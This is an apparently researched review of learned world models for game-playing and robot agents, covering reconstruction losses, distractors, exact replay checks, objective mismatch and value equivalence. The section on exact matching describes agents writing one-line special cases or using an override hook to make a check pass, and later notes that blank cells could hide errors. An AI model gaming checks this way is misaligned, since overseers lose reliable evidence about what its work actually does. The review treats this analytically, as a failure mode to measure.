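Suppose a game is shown as 64 by 64 greyscale images in which a four-pixel ball moves in front of a changing background. The ball's brightness differs from its surroundings by 1, and each background pixel varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the decoder leaves out the ball, the squared error is 4 × 1² = 4. If it draws the ball but replaces the background with its average, the error is about 4,096 × 0.1², or 41, which is ten times as large. So if the latent state has room for only one of them, the loss is lower when it keeps the background, even if the whole game depends on the ball.

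This comparison assumes that the background is as easy to store as the ball, which depends on the background. If every pixel flickered independently, the model would need thousands of numbers to describe the flicker, and each would reduce the reconstruction error by only 0.01. The ball needs just two numbers, its row and column, which reduce the error by 2 each, so the model would store the ball first. In a video, though, large areas brighten and darken together. If ten independent patterns accounted equally for all the variation, each would reduce the error by about 4. By this rough count, the model would store the background before the ball unless describing the background took more than about 20 patterns.

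Dreamer's KL term should help somewhat, because it penalizes the model for storing unpredictable content. But the penalty isn't always enough, since DreamerV3 still stored the random position of the shape in Zhang and colleagues' test world.

Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun gave a more general version of the argument in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception* (2024). They argued that reconstruction teaches a network the patterns that account for most of the variation between pixels, which may be the wrong ones for recognising what a picture shows. They split small photographs into such patterns and trained classifiers on different sets of them. Accuracy was 45% with the patterns that explained the top 90% of the variance, and 55% with an overlapping set from the bottom that explained only 20%. Classifying photographs is a different job from controlling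 an agent, but the ball has the same problem because it accounts for very little of the variance.

### Moving backgrounds and lookalikes

The Distracting Control Suite, released in 2021, tests this by adding real video backgrounds, a drifting camera and random colour changes to the control tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies have to walk, run or hop.

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) used four of its tasks in *Segment to Focus* to study latent action models, which learn from video with no record of the actions. One network compares two frames and summarises the change in a list of numbers, the latent action. Another network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the latent action, and the loss is squared pixel error. When only the body moves, the latent action has to describe what the body did, but when the background also moves, describing the background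 may lower the loss more than describing the body.

A simple linear probe was trained to recover the true actions from the latent actions, with its error scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. For LAPO, the standard method, the error rose from 0.30 on plain backgrounds to 0.51 with distractors. A policy trained to imitate the recorded behaviour through these latent actions earned 24% of the expert's return on plain backgrounds and 8% with distractors. LAPO doesn't plan, so these figures measure damage to the learned representation and to imitation, not to planning.

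Zhang and colleagues tested DreamerV3 and their own system, STARWM, on six DeepMind Control tasks, with and without video in the background. The video played in order in one condition and showed a random frame at each step in the other. DreamerV3 did as well as STARWM on plain backgrounds but fell well behind it overall with video. STARWM also reconstructs images, so the comparison suggests that the problem is reconstructing everything with equal weight.

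*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses distractors that look like the object the agent is controlling, unlike video backgrounds. The researchers cut moving objects out of other recordings, recoloured them and pasted them into the scene, so that a robot pushing a T-shaped block would see up to eight more T-shaped blocks moving about. They made nine versions of each recording, with zero to eight distractors and the same actions, goal and target movement. The three tasks were crossing two rooms, pushing the block and moving a cube with a robot arm.

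With eight distractors, existing models kept an average of only 42.0% of the success rate they had without any. Training them on scenes with the same number of distractors didn't reliably fix this. These models predict latent states and don't reconstruct pixels, so distractors can hurt a model's performance even without a reconstruction loss.

The researchers' own model, ConfigWM, kept 83.8%. It receives a sentence naming the object that matters, and it learns from pairs of cluttered and clean pictures to represent only that object. Much of its success depends on the sentence. When the researchers named the wrong object, average success across the distractor levels fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% achieved by random actions. The other models had no such sentence, so the comparison measures the benefit of this extra information at least as much as the benefit of a better architecture.

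### Masking the loss

The simplest way to keep reconstruction and stop paying for scenery is to leave the scenery out of the loss. Fechner and colleagues do this in a method called MaskLAM. A segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to an object, finds the agent in every frame after someone has drawn a box around it in the first. If M is 1 on the agent's pixels and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

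L = Σᵢ Mᵢ (ôᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σᵢ Mᵢ,

where oᵢ is the recorded brightness of pixel i and ôᵢ the predicted one. With a mask around the ball in the grey image, leaving out the ball costs 4/4 = 1 and leaving out the background costs nothing.

These are the results on the four tasks from the Distracting Control Suite. LAOM-Labels, included for comparison, learns its latent actions with the help of 128,000 recorded true actions.

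| Method | Probe error, plain | Probe error, distractors | Return, plain | Return, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.30 | 0.51 | 24% | 8% |
| MaskLAM, masks from the segmentation model | 0.21 | 0.23 | 49% | 36% |
| MaskLAM, perfect masks | 0.20 | 0.21 | 51% | 38% |
| LAOM-Labels | 0.21 | 0.22 | 61% | 57% |

Masking helped even on plain backgrounds, perhaps because a still scene also has floor and sky that use up capacity. In another test with distractors, a list of 64 numbers trained with the mask described the actions as well as a list of 256 trained without it. This is fairly direct evidence that training without the mask wasted capacity.

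The masks didn't need to be exact. On a second set of tasks, MaskLAM's probe error stayed below LAPO's even when perfect masks were shrunk or expanded by up to three pixels. But on the Distracting Control Suite, distractors lowered MaskLAM's returns but hardly changed its probe error, so being able to recover the actions from the latent list doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

A mask also removes anything important that its designer forgot to keep. If a mask for the corridor agent kept only the player, the model would have no reason to reproduce the bar, the only visible sign of the time limit. Fechner and colleagues reduce this risk by masking the loss but not the input, so the network still receives whatever the agent touches. In one task, the network attended to the ground under a running cheetah, even though the ground was outside the mask. But the results were statistically indistinguishable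 when they blanked the background in the input instead of masking the loss, so their tests don't show a practical benefit from keeping the background visible.

### Separating the agent from the scenery

A model can instead reconstruct the whole image but keep irrelevant detail out of its predictions. Earlier systems such as TIA and Denoised MDP do this by splitting the latent state into relevant and irrelevant parts. Zhang and colleagues object that the training signals in such systems conflict, because reconstruction trains the encoder to keep everything while the other signals train the same encoder to separate relevant information from irrelevant.

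STARWM makes the split earlier, while the encoder's output is still arranged as a grid of 8 by 8 places. Several learned "queries" each spread their attention over this grid. The content they attend to goes into a dynamics stream, which feeds Dreamer's usual prediction machinery. A residual stream holds the rest, and the model discards it when it imagines the future. To redraw the picture, the decoder mixes the two at every place:

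mixture = m × dynamics stream + (1 − m) × residual stream,

where m is the total attention at that place, capped at 1. If m is 0.9 where the ball is, 90% of the mixture there comes from the dynamics stream, which therefore has to store the ball's appearance.

STARWM blocks reconstruction gradients from training its attention, because they might make the queries drift to the largest moving thing in the picture. It uses two other signals instead. The first trains the network to predict the agent's action from the attended parts of two successive frames, which draws attention to whatever the action changed. The second, temporal contrastive learning, trains the attended content to resemble the next frame's more than content from elsewhere in the data. When the researchers let reconstruction and the other losses train the attention too, performance under random video collapsed.

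In the invented world with the randomly placed shape, STARWM kept the shape's form, size and colour almost perfectly through 15 imagined steps but discarded most of the information about its position. When the position followed a predictable path instead, STARWM kept that too. STARWM did best on five of the six control tasks with random video frames. When the video played in order, R2-Dreamer, which does not reconstruct pixels, did best on most of the tasks.

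STARWM has particular trouble with things that matter to the task but that the agent doesn't control. In the Reacher task, an arm has to touch a target that stays still. STARWM's return was 690 with random video frames but only 391 with ordered video. The target stood out only because it stayed the same throughout an episode, and ordered video is also consistent from frame to frame, so the contrastive signal could pick out the video instead. Letting reward prediction help train the attention raised the return with ordered video to 789. In another task, where the agent has to catch a swinging ball in a cup, the same change raised returns from 98 to 303 with random frames and from 114 to 304 with ordered video. The grid can also be too coarse for tiny objects, even though the method is meant to preserve small things against large backgrounds. All these results are averages over only three training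 runs.

### Editing distractors out

Masks and separate streams work during training, so they can't anticipate every object that might turn up later. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, edit the picture when the robot is about to act. Their robot arm had to move a toy pepper from a cutting board to a pan, in a toy kitchen where they had placed objects absent from its world model's training data, such as a parcel and a kettle. Their method, ReOI, works in five steps:

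1. The world model predicts the result of a familiar, safe movement.
2. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the first and fifth predicted frames and lists objects that have vanished or warped, a sign that the world model doesn't know them.
3. Other models cut those objects out of the real picture and fill the gaps.
4. The world model predicts the results of the robot's possible plans from the edited picture.
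5. The system pastes the objects back into the predicted frames at their estimated depth, and GPT-4o chooses a plan that looks safe and does the job.

In ten trials per method, the success rate was 70% with ReOI and 20% with the unedited picture, and the collision rates were 10% and 40%, respectively. A more cautious method, which did not rely on predictions for unfamiliar scenes, also had 10% collisions but never completed the task. The samples are small, and if ReOI and the unedited picture worked equally well, a gap in success rate at least this large in ReOI's favour would still appear about 3% or 4% of the time.

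The underlying model, DINO-WM, predicts image features and has a separately trained decoder, so ReOI doesn't depend on a reconstruction loss. ReOI also handles only objects that stay still. The last step matters because some of these "distractors" were obstacles. The kettle had nothing to do with the pepper, but the arm could still hit it. The world model never predicts contact with a removed object, so the predicted outcome of a bad plan may show the gripper passing through the kettle. GPT-4o should then reject the plan.

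### Details that only look incidental

The main reply to this complaint is that a seemingly irrelevant detail may determine what the agent should do, and the designer may not know which detail this is. The kettle is one example. Another is the bar in tu93, which fills less than 2% of the picture but shows how long the attempt will last.

*Diffusion for World Modeling: Visual Details Matter in Atari* (2024) argued for keeping visual detail in world models. Many world models of the time compressed each frame into a small set of codes and predicted the next codes. The paper's method, DIAMOND, instead predicted the next frame's pixels directly, by removing noise from a random image, and trained an agent entirely inside these predictions. The paper tested DIAMOND on Atari 100k, which allows an agent about two hours of experience in each of 26 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a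 human player scores 1, DIAMOND averaged 1.46, the best result until then for an agent trained only inside a world model.

DIAMOND did particularly well in games where a few pixels matter, such as Asterix, Breakout and Road Runner. IRIS, an earlier model that represented images as codes, sometimes turned an enemy into a reward and back again between frames of Asterix. An agent trained inside that model would get inconsistent feedback about which objects to touch. This makes it plausible that visual detail helped DIAMOND, but its whole design differed from that of IRIS, so we can't tell from the scores how much the detail contributed.

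*JEDI* (2025) complicated the result by pointing out that a few games inflate such averages because agents far outplay people in them, especially agents trained on pixel-based diffusion models. It returned to predicting in a latent space. Dreamer 4 falls between the two approaches, since it removes noise from compressed frames. Neither system settles how much detail an agent needs.

Which details are incidental depends on the task, so there may be no general answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't learn from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters. Rewards can provide that information, as in Reacher. But scarce rewards are a main reason for using reconstruction, so the designers who need it most may have the least evidence about what the model could safely ignore.

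### Exact matching and special cases

Exact replay checking avoids the area problem because any mismatch fails the program, however small it is. A program that leaves out the four-pixel ball fails, and so does one that leaves out the background. Missing a single dark cell in the corridor's bar counts as much as missing a whole wall of wallpaper.

The drawback is that decorative details count as much as the bar. If a neural model leaves out a decorative star that blinks, its loss is only slightly higher, but a program that leaves it out fails the check every time the star blinks. The agent then has to find the rule behind the blinking, add a special case for that moment or, in Rodionov's set-up, patch the picture with the override hook. Finding the rule may take many observations and a special case takes only one line of code, so an agent told to make the check pass has a reason to write special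 cases even when it understands everything that matters in the game.

Writing special cases for a star would probably do little harm, but the same habit can hide a useful clue. If an agent writes that the bar loses a cell at step 3, the check passes and the agent no longer has an immediate reason to look for the cause.

### Tycho's blank cells and variants

Tycho's answer is to let the program admit that it doesn't know. Its renderer can return −1 for a cell instead of a colour, which means that it makes no prediction there. The check then compares only the cells that the program has claimed, of which there must be at least one. It also reports coverage, the share of cells claimed:

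coverage = claimed cells / 4,096.

When the view scrolls and reveals an area the player has never seen, the program can predict how the familiar part will move and leave the new strip blank, instead of inventing a map to pass the check.

For a display that could show one of a few things, the program can return up to five complete alternative pictures, called variants. The prediction passes if all the claimed cells match any one of them. Lehmann and colleagues illustrate this with the bar in tu93, which tracks a hidden move budget. After one move it has 63 lit cells, and the formula given earlier leaves three possibilities for the next move:

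| Lit cells after the second move | Move budgets that would produce them |
|---|---|
| 61 | 43 to 51 |
| 62 | 52 to 85 |
| 63 | 86 to 127 |

A program that allowed only one answer would have to guess, and would fail if it guessed wrong. With three variants, it passes whichever bar appears, without a special case. But the variants only prevent failures over how the bar is drawn. Tycho still has to choose one budget to plan with, because a budget of 45 and a budget of 120 would end the attempt at very different times.

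In one run on a later level of tu93, Claude Opus 4.8's program left the whole bar blank. It reduced the picture to a map of 9 by 13 rooms and recorded walls, hazards, the goal and a move budget. Every prediction it made on that level passed, at 98% coverage. A search of the map found a 13-move route that removed a hazard on the way to the goal, and the route worked, so the program didn't need to draw the bar to find a working plan.

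Leaving cells blank could also hide a mistake. If the bar is blank, the check can't catch a wrong move budget until the attempt ends. In the version of Tycho that repairs models automatically, coverage below 75% triggers a repair, but a program could leave out the bar and nearly a thousand other cells without triggering one. Lehmann and colleagues chose the 75% figure during development and didn't test others. They rely mainly on instructing the player to treat displays as possible clues rather than decoration, and the model builder to leave blank only the cells it can't determine.

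In most runs, agents rarely used either device. By the end of its run, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs had left cells blank in 0.3% of the graded steps and used variants in 0.4%. They reproduced the complete picture exactly in 98.8% of steps, so drawing every cell was evidently not very difficult for that model. Opus 4.8 used blanks much more, in 30.8% of steps, when a single agent both played and wrote the program. Even then, only 22% of its predictions passed, which suggests that allowing a poor model to leave cells blank isn't enough to make its predictions pass.

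### What is known about overfitting in code

One could measure this directly by taking a program that passes the replay, testing it on new situations, and tracing its errors to special cases. None of the work described here does this, though Tycho's records contain some indirect evidence.

In the version with automatic repair, programs passed 88.1% of the graded predictions they made before an action, while the final programs passed 99.97% when replaying the record. Overfitting would produce such a gap, but so would mechanisms that the game hadn't yet shown, because a program can't predict those. The two figures also cover somewhat different sets of steps, so the 12-point gap is at best a loose upper limit on the harm from special cases.

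The steps just after a repair are more informative, because if an agent merely patched the failed step, its new program would predict the next one no better than the old program. Lehmann and colleagues found that after a failed prediction and an automatic repair, the next prediction passed in 354 of 531 cases, or about two-thirds. When the player decided for itself whether to call in a model builder, the figure was 29 of 73, or 40%. Some of those next steps may have been easy to predict, and some failures may have come from another new mechanism, so neither figure gives the share of repairs that were mere patches.

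Programs can generalise well in individual games. In cd82, a program that matched all 38 graded steps from the first four levels also drew the opening picture of the fifth correctly, and its 13-action plan completed that level on the first attempt. In tr87, a game about translating symbols, GPT-5.6 Sol's program worked out each level's layout from the picture instead of using the level number. It solved the last level, which combined rules from two earlier ones, in 24 actions, against a human baseline of 146. A collection of special cases would have been very unlikely to achieve either result. But Lehmann and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate what a good program can do, so the examples don't show how often agents write one.

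Rodionov's ablation measured scores and costs, not special cases, so it can't fill the gap. The agent with exact replay scored highest, so any overfitting that the check caused did not outweigh the benefits of the whole package. Researchers could test for overfitting more directly with programs saved during play. They could freeze each program at the end of a level, run it on the next level's record, and count only the errors in mechanisms that had already appeared in earlier levels. Comparing agents that must match every cell with agents that may leave some blank would show whether exact matching makes those errors more common.

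## Does a more accurate model lead to better decisions?

A more accurate model does not necessarily lead to better decisions, because an accuracy score counts every prediction, while a decision depends on only some of them. The corridor game, which has 126 possible transitions before an attempt ends, gives an extreme example. Suppose one program leaves the bar fully lit forever but has the right rules for movement and the goal. When tested from the correct state each time, it draws the next picture correctly for only 6 of the 126 transitions, the ones that belong to the first two actions. Another program is perfect except that it puts a wall between cells 6 and 7, so it gets 120 transitions right. An agent that plans with the first program finds the seven-action win, while an agent that plans with the second finds no way to win, even though the second program is twenty times as accurate.

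### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. Objective mismatch arises when designers optimise one quantity in the hope of improving another. Training chooses the model's parameters θ to make the recorded next states as likely as possible:

maximise Σᵢ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ),

where sᵢ is a recorded state, aᵢ the action and s′ᵢ the state that followed. The agent then uses the model to choose the actions with the highest expected reward:

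maximise E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

The first formula doesn't include reward, so training doesn't distinguish between an error that ruins a plan and an equally improbable error that doesn't affect it.

The researchers tested how much this matters on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They collected 1,000 models of the first task and 2,400 of the second, measured the likelihood each model assigned to recorded data, and had a planner use each model to control the task. When the data came from expert behaviour, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions. When the data covered the whole range of states, there was no clear trend. This makes sense if accuracy matters mainly in the situations a good plan passes through, because expert recordings consist mostly of those situations.

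On the cart task, reward also peaked at a very different point in training from when prediction error was lowest. Some models became worse at controlling the cart while their error on held-out data was still falling, so a designer who kept the most accurate version would have kept a worse controller.

In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues set out to lower a model's reward without lowering its likelihood. They started with a cart model that achieved a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and altered only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. They used a search procedure that looked for changes that reduced the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of likelihood. The altered model's reward was 98, and its likelihood was slightly higher than before. Its plans looked much like the original's except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions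 led the planner to choose a very different action.

This result shows that a model can keep its likelihood and still lose much of its usefulness. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers searched for one deliberately. The scatter among the 3,400 ordinary models is better evidence on that point, though it comes from two simple tasks and one planning method. Later work suggests that the problem is wider. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the proposed solutions and reports that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the agent's actions.

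One remedy is to give errors near a good trajectory more weight. Lambert and colleagues multiplied the loss on each transition by a factor proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from the best known trajectory. A transition at distance 2 then counts about 14% as much as one on the trajectory. This helped when training data were scarce, but the designer had to know a good trajectory beforehand, which is largely what the model is meant to help find. Keeping only data very close to the trajectory also made control worse, because the model predicted poorly when the cart strayed from it.

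*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trained the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from the model's, the model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's transitions look unrealistic. The agent matched earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is difficult.

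### Tycho's four policies

The most direct evidence on programs comes from a comparison that Lehmann and colleagues ran with their Tycho system in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games under four policies for maintaining a world model:

- With no world model, the player reasoned directly, though it could still search its record and run Python.
- With the "single" policy, the player could write and edit a program itself.
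- With the "orchestrator" policy, the player could ask a separate agent, the builder, to write or repair the program.
- With the "trigger" policy, Tycho called the builder automatically whenever the program failed a check, and also at each new level and after each fatal attempt.

Only the player could act in the game. Every policy played each game once, with the same limits of 3,500 calls to the language model and $750 per game.

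| Policy | RHAE | Games completed | Levels completed | Predictions accepted | Program usable before an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 79.07 | 19 | 157 | none made | none |
| Player writes it | 85.36 | 19 | 162 | 13.9% | 89.3% |
| Builder on request | 88.49 | 21 | 166 | 16.2% | 83.5% |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 18 | 162 | 88.1% | 52.0% |

The fourth column of figures gives the share of graded predictions in which every cell that the program gave a definite value was correct. The program made these predictions before the player acted. Automatic repair made the programs more than five times as accurate by this measure, but the policy that used it scored lower than the other two policies with programs. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions don't by themselves ensure good play.

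### How strong is that conclusion?

The comparison provides much weaker evidence that accuracy is harmful. The builder on request beat automatic repair by 5.43 points on average, but it won only ten games, lost four and tied eleven. Lehmann and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the choice of games by repeatedly drawing sets of 25 from the same games, with repeats allowed. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −6.73 to 16.44 points, so a different mix of games could easily have reversed the order. Repeating the runs might also have changed the order, and the interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

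Only one of the five differences they report has an interval that excludes zero. In that comparison, the builder on request scored 9.42 points higher than no world model, but the lead may be inflated because they selected the policy that had scored highest in a single run.

The 88.1% also leaves out almost half of the actions, those for which no program was usable. If each of these counts as a wrong prediction, the accuracy of automatic repair falls to 45.5%, still far above the 12.4% and 13.5% of the other two.

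Automatic repair called the builder 1,192 times, compared with 147 for the builder on request, and used almost twice as many language-model calls in total. Five of its seven unfinished games ended at the call limit. It might have completed more levels with a higher limit, so its score partly reflects the extra calls it used to make the model more accurate.

With automatic repair, the player used about 57% of the human baseline actions on the levels it completed, compared with 60% for the builder on request and 70% for no world model. But the policies completed different levels. When each policy is compared with no world model on the levels both completed, the builder on request used 18.9% fewer actions and automatic repair used 11.9% fewer. Accuracy may have helped the player waste fewer moves, but these figures can't establish that.

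The accuracy measure is also strict, because one wrong cell fails a prediction and one early mistake can make every later picture wrong. The corridor program with the frozen bar shows that such errors may matter little to a planner. The final programs from the builder-on-request runs got 97.2% of the claimed cells right, but only 45.6% of their transitions passed. A program can therefore have a low pass rate because it gets a counter wrong, even if it predicts everything the player needs correctly.

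Two later runs of the on-request policy fit this reading. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100. GPT-5.6 Sol's final programs passed on 99.5% of transitions and Opus 5's on 70.3%, yet Opus 5 needed fewer actions. An agent can therefore play extremely well with programs that often get part of the picture wrong. These runs don't show that less accurate programs are better, because the two models differ in many other ways. There is also little reason to blame checking itself, since the agent with exact replay scored highest in Rodionov's ablation.

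### Correct rules do not supply the goal

Lehmann and colleagues also measured whether the programs could predict the end of a level. Among completions for which a usable program existed, the player's own programs predicted 21.1%, the builder-on-request programs 20.0% and the automatically repaired programs 77.7%. As shares of all the levels completed under each policy, these are about 19%, 19% and 54%. The programs could be tested on twelve, six and four deaths, respectively, and predicted none of them.

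The automatically repaired programs did much better in hindsight. By the end of the runs, they recognised 98.1% of the recorded completions and all 20 recorded deaths. An agent can easily add a rule for a fatal hazard after dying, but the rule would have been more useful before the action that killed it.

As the example of the corridor player who kept losing showed, a program can match the whole record without containing the goal. An ordinary action tests the rules of movement and display across thousands of cells, but all it shows about the goal is that the new state isn't it. Even a win may not identify the goal. If a player wins after pressing RIGHT seven times, the goal could be to reach cell 7 or to press RIGHT seven times.

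The game sk48 shows how an otherwise accurate program can mislead an agent. The builder wrote a simulator of a gripper and blocks, and repeatedly reported that it reproduced the observed transitions exactly. No level had yet ended, so the player and the builder took a display on the screen as a picture of the goal. They tried a horizontal train of colours, a vertical arrangement, and then several variants that included the gripper. The simulator found a long plan for each, and each plan produced the arrangement without completing the level. The agent used 314 actions and 13 builder calls and never completed a level.

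The policy with automatic repair had a lower average score, but it completed all eight levels of sk48. It also recognised completions better than the other policies did, so a poor grasp of the goal is unlikely to explain the lower score. The time and calls it used for repairs seem a more plausible explanation. This is uncertain, because the programs could be tested on completions only where the agent had completed a level.

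### Planning when the goal is known

A result with simpler worlds looks like a much stronger case for accuracy. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, used a small simulation of a software team that ships features and accumulates debt and bugs. A language model received the rules in plain English and wrote them as a program. The planner also received the score it had to maximise after twelve steps:

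features shipped − bugs − ½ × debt.

At each step, the planner tried every sequence of three actions in its model, picked the best one, and took its first action in the true environment. It scored 7.5 with the program, the same as when it planned in the true environment. A simple rule without a model scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. When the planner instead used a language model to predict each next state, it scored 0.0, worse than either method without a model.

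The program and the true environment had to score the same because the same planner makes identical plans with two models whose predictions are identical. The language model's score of 0.0 is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of wrong predictions, shorter search and formatting failures. Its predictions took so long that the planner searched only two steps ahead, and an episode still took 86 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds with the program. When the software could not read the language model's answer, it assumed that nothing had changed, which could make a useful action look useless.

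A second comparison is more informative because it includes models of intermediate accuracy. Schwoebel and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 10,000 recorded transitions each, in two symbolic worlds. The table shows how often each predicted a test transition exactly, how often a whole rollout was exact, and what score a planner achieved with it:

| Model | Exact predictions | Exact rollouts | Score |
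|---|---|---|---|
| Program written from the rules | 100% | 100% | 7.5 |
| Copies the most similar recorded transition | 100% | 77% | 5.7 |
| Linear rules on transformed variables | 75% | 44% | 5.6 |
| Small neural network | 70% | 19% | −2.6 |
| Linear rules | 46% | 19% | −7.4 |

Scores generally rise with accuracy, but very unevenly. The copying model gains only 0.1 points when its exact predictions increase from 75% to 100%, yet the difference between 70% and 75% separates a harmful model from a useful one. The neural network and the plain linear model get the same share of rollouts exactly right, but their scores differ by almost five points. A designer can't tell from a model's error rate where it is wrong or whether a planner will go there.

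The planning test used only one hand-written world, and the paper's programs came from a language model with just 7 billion parameters, running on a laptop. The task was also much easier than ARC-AGI-3, because the system was given both the rules and the goal. When the language model had to infer the rules from 1,000 recorded transitions, its program's accuracy on test transitions fell from 100% to 43%. Other language models, including larger ones, did no better, which suggests that the recordings did not contain enough evidence to infer the rules. Even with the rules written out, accuracy fell from 100% with four interacting rules to 15% with sixteen.

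This also helps reconcile the result with Tycho's. If the agent's goal is already known, better rules lead fairly directly to better plans. The sk48 agent had good rules but had not identified its goal.

### Convincing videos and successful actions

Designers of video world models have often judged them by how realistic their videos look. One standard measure, Fréchet Video Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real videos. A model can do well on such a measure while ignoring the agent's actions. For example, a model of a corridor might always generate a sharp, realistic video of the player walking right to the goal, whatever keys the player presses. Every plan would then appear equally good, so an agent could not use the model to choose between them.

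*World-in-World* (2025) placed different video models in the same planning procedure across four interactive environments and measured how often the agent completed its task. Visual quality alone didn't guarantee success. Controllability, or how well the video follows the specified actions, mattered more. Further training on recorded actions and observations helped more than switching to a better video generator. Agents also did substantially better when they used more computation for planning. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, says the result challenges the assumption that a model with a better Fréchet Video Distance is a better simulator.

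A later comparison, *WorldArena* (2026), found a similar gap. The commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored highest for visual and aesthetic quality but showed limited improvement on measures specific to robots and physical interaction. Models built for such tasks did better on structure and interaction. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) adds that interactive tests are more demanding because small errors accumulate when an agent repeatedly acts on generated futures.

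A video model can also help a designer choose between robot policies without running each one on a real robot, but to do this it needs to predict which policies succeed. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) argues that evaluations of such models must therefore include "action fidelity", which is whether changing the actions given to the model produces the right change in what the robot does to objects and in the outcome.

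*ProWorld* (2026) compared success rates inside its video model with real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Two other models, Cosmos 3 Nano and Ctrl-World, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.33. These figures are imprecise because there are only 12 points. Assuming the points are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.83 to 0.99 for ProWorld's model and 0.16 to 0.90 for Cosmos 3 Nano.

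A model can also overestimate how often policies succeed despite a high correlation between its predictions and real results. ProWorld's fitted line predicted a success rate of about 18% for a policy that never succeeded in reality. That prediction fell to about 11% after the model's designers added recordings of failures to the training data. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, because correlation mostly reflects whether the model separates better policies from worse ones. A high correlation is therefore enough for picking the best of several policies, but not for deciding whether that policy is safe to use.

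Task success can also be a misleading measure of a video model. Some tests extract the robot's movements from a generated video and carry them out in a simulator. *RoboProbe* (2026) points out that the software that extracts the movements may cause a failure even if the video was right. World-in-World avoids this problem because it uses the video model to score proposed actions, which requires no extraction.

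### When accuracy pays

According to Lehmann and colleagues, a plan is certain to work if, at every step, the cells the program claims match the real picture, its predicted outcome is right, and the next action is available. Errors anywhere else can't harm that plan. The corridor program with the frozen bar would meet this condition for the seven-action win if it left the bar blank, as Tycho allows.

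A plan will work if the model predicts every step of it correctly, but it may not be the best plan. A model that wrongly puts a wall across a shortcut may still predict every step of a longer route correctly, and an agent that keeps taking that route will never discover the shortcut. The agent also can't confirm that the model's predictions for a new route are correct before taking it. Accuracy therefore matters most around the routes that a planner is likely to consider, including those it might wrongly reject.

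Which routes those are depends on the task. When Lambert and colleagues used their cart models to move the cart to new positions, the models worked well near the original target and worse farther away, where they had seen less data. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues more generally that a model fitted closely to one task is often acceptable if the task stays the same, but that the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes. In the corridor game, modelling the bar becomes worth the effort only on the level that requires 14 actions.

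Making a model more accurate also uses money that the agent could spend on other things. Lehmann and colleagues recalculated the scores as if each game had stopped at a lower spending limit. At $100 per game, the player with no world model was ahead of both the player that wrote its own program and the policy with automatic repair, because the work on the programs hadn't yet improved play enough to justify its cost. The builder on request reached 86.57 points by $250, and another $500 per game added less than two points. Its total estimated cost was about $5,780, close to the $5,660 for no world model, whereas automatic repair cost about $8,030. The agents didn't know about the lower limits and might have spent their money differently if they had. Still, if an agent has a decent program but no idea of the goal, an action that tests a guess about the goal is probably a better use of money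 than another repair.

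## Can an agent plan well with a model that reconstructs nothing?

An agent can plan well on many tasks with a model that reconstructs nothing. A planner never uses most of what a reconstruction objective makes a model learn, so a designer can remove the decoder and train the model to predict something else. The model can predict rewards and values, its own next latent state, or only the distinctions between situations that affect later rewards. Each choice lets the model discard information, which hurts the agent's performance only if the agent turns out to need that information.

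### Predicting only reward and value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a model with limited capacity should spend it on whatever the planner will use. Many planners work by repeatedly applying a Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, the update is

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

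where π chooses the action a, the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′, and γ discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the corridor player has pressed RIGHT twice and presses it again, with γ = 0.9 and no reward. If v is the player's cell number, the true update is 0.9 × 3. A model that leaves the bar lit forever gives the same result, so it is value equivalent for this function. If v is instead the number of lit bar cells, the true update is still 0.9 × 3, but the model gives 0.9 × 4, so it is not value equivalent for that function.

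Adding functions and policies therefore rules out more models. In a world with ten states and two actions, a table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues derive an upper limit on how many stay free when the updates must match. With two policies that between them cover both actions, five independent functions reduce the limit to 100, and ten reduce it to zero, which leaves only the true table.

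In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) let a model ignore anything as long as it gives each policy the right value, meaning the discounted reward the policy is expected to collect. Many inaccurate models do this, because a model can predict anything about a feature that doesn't affect any policy's value, such as a decorative star beside the corridor. Yet the best policy in any model that meets the requirement is also the best policy in the real environment.

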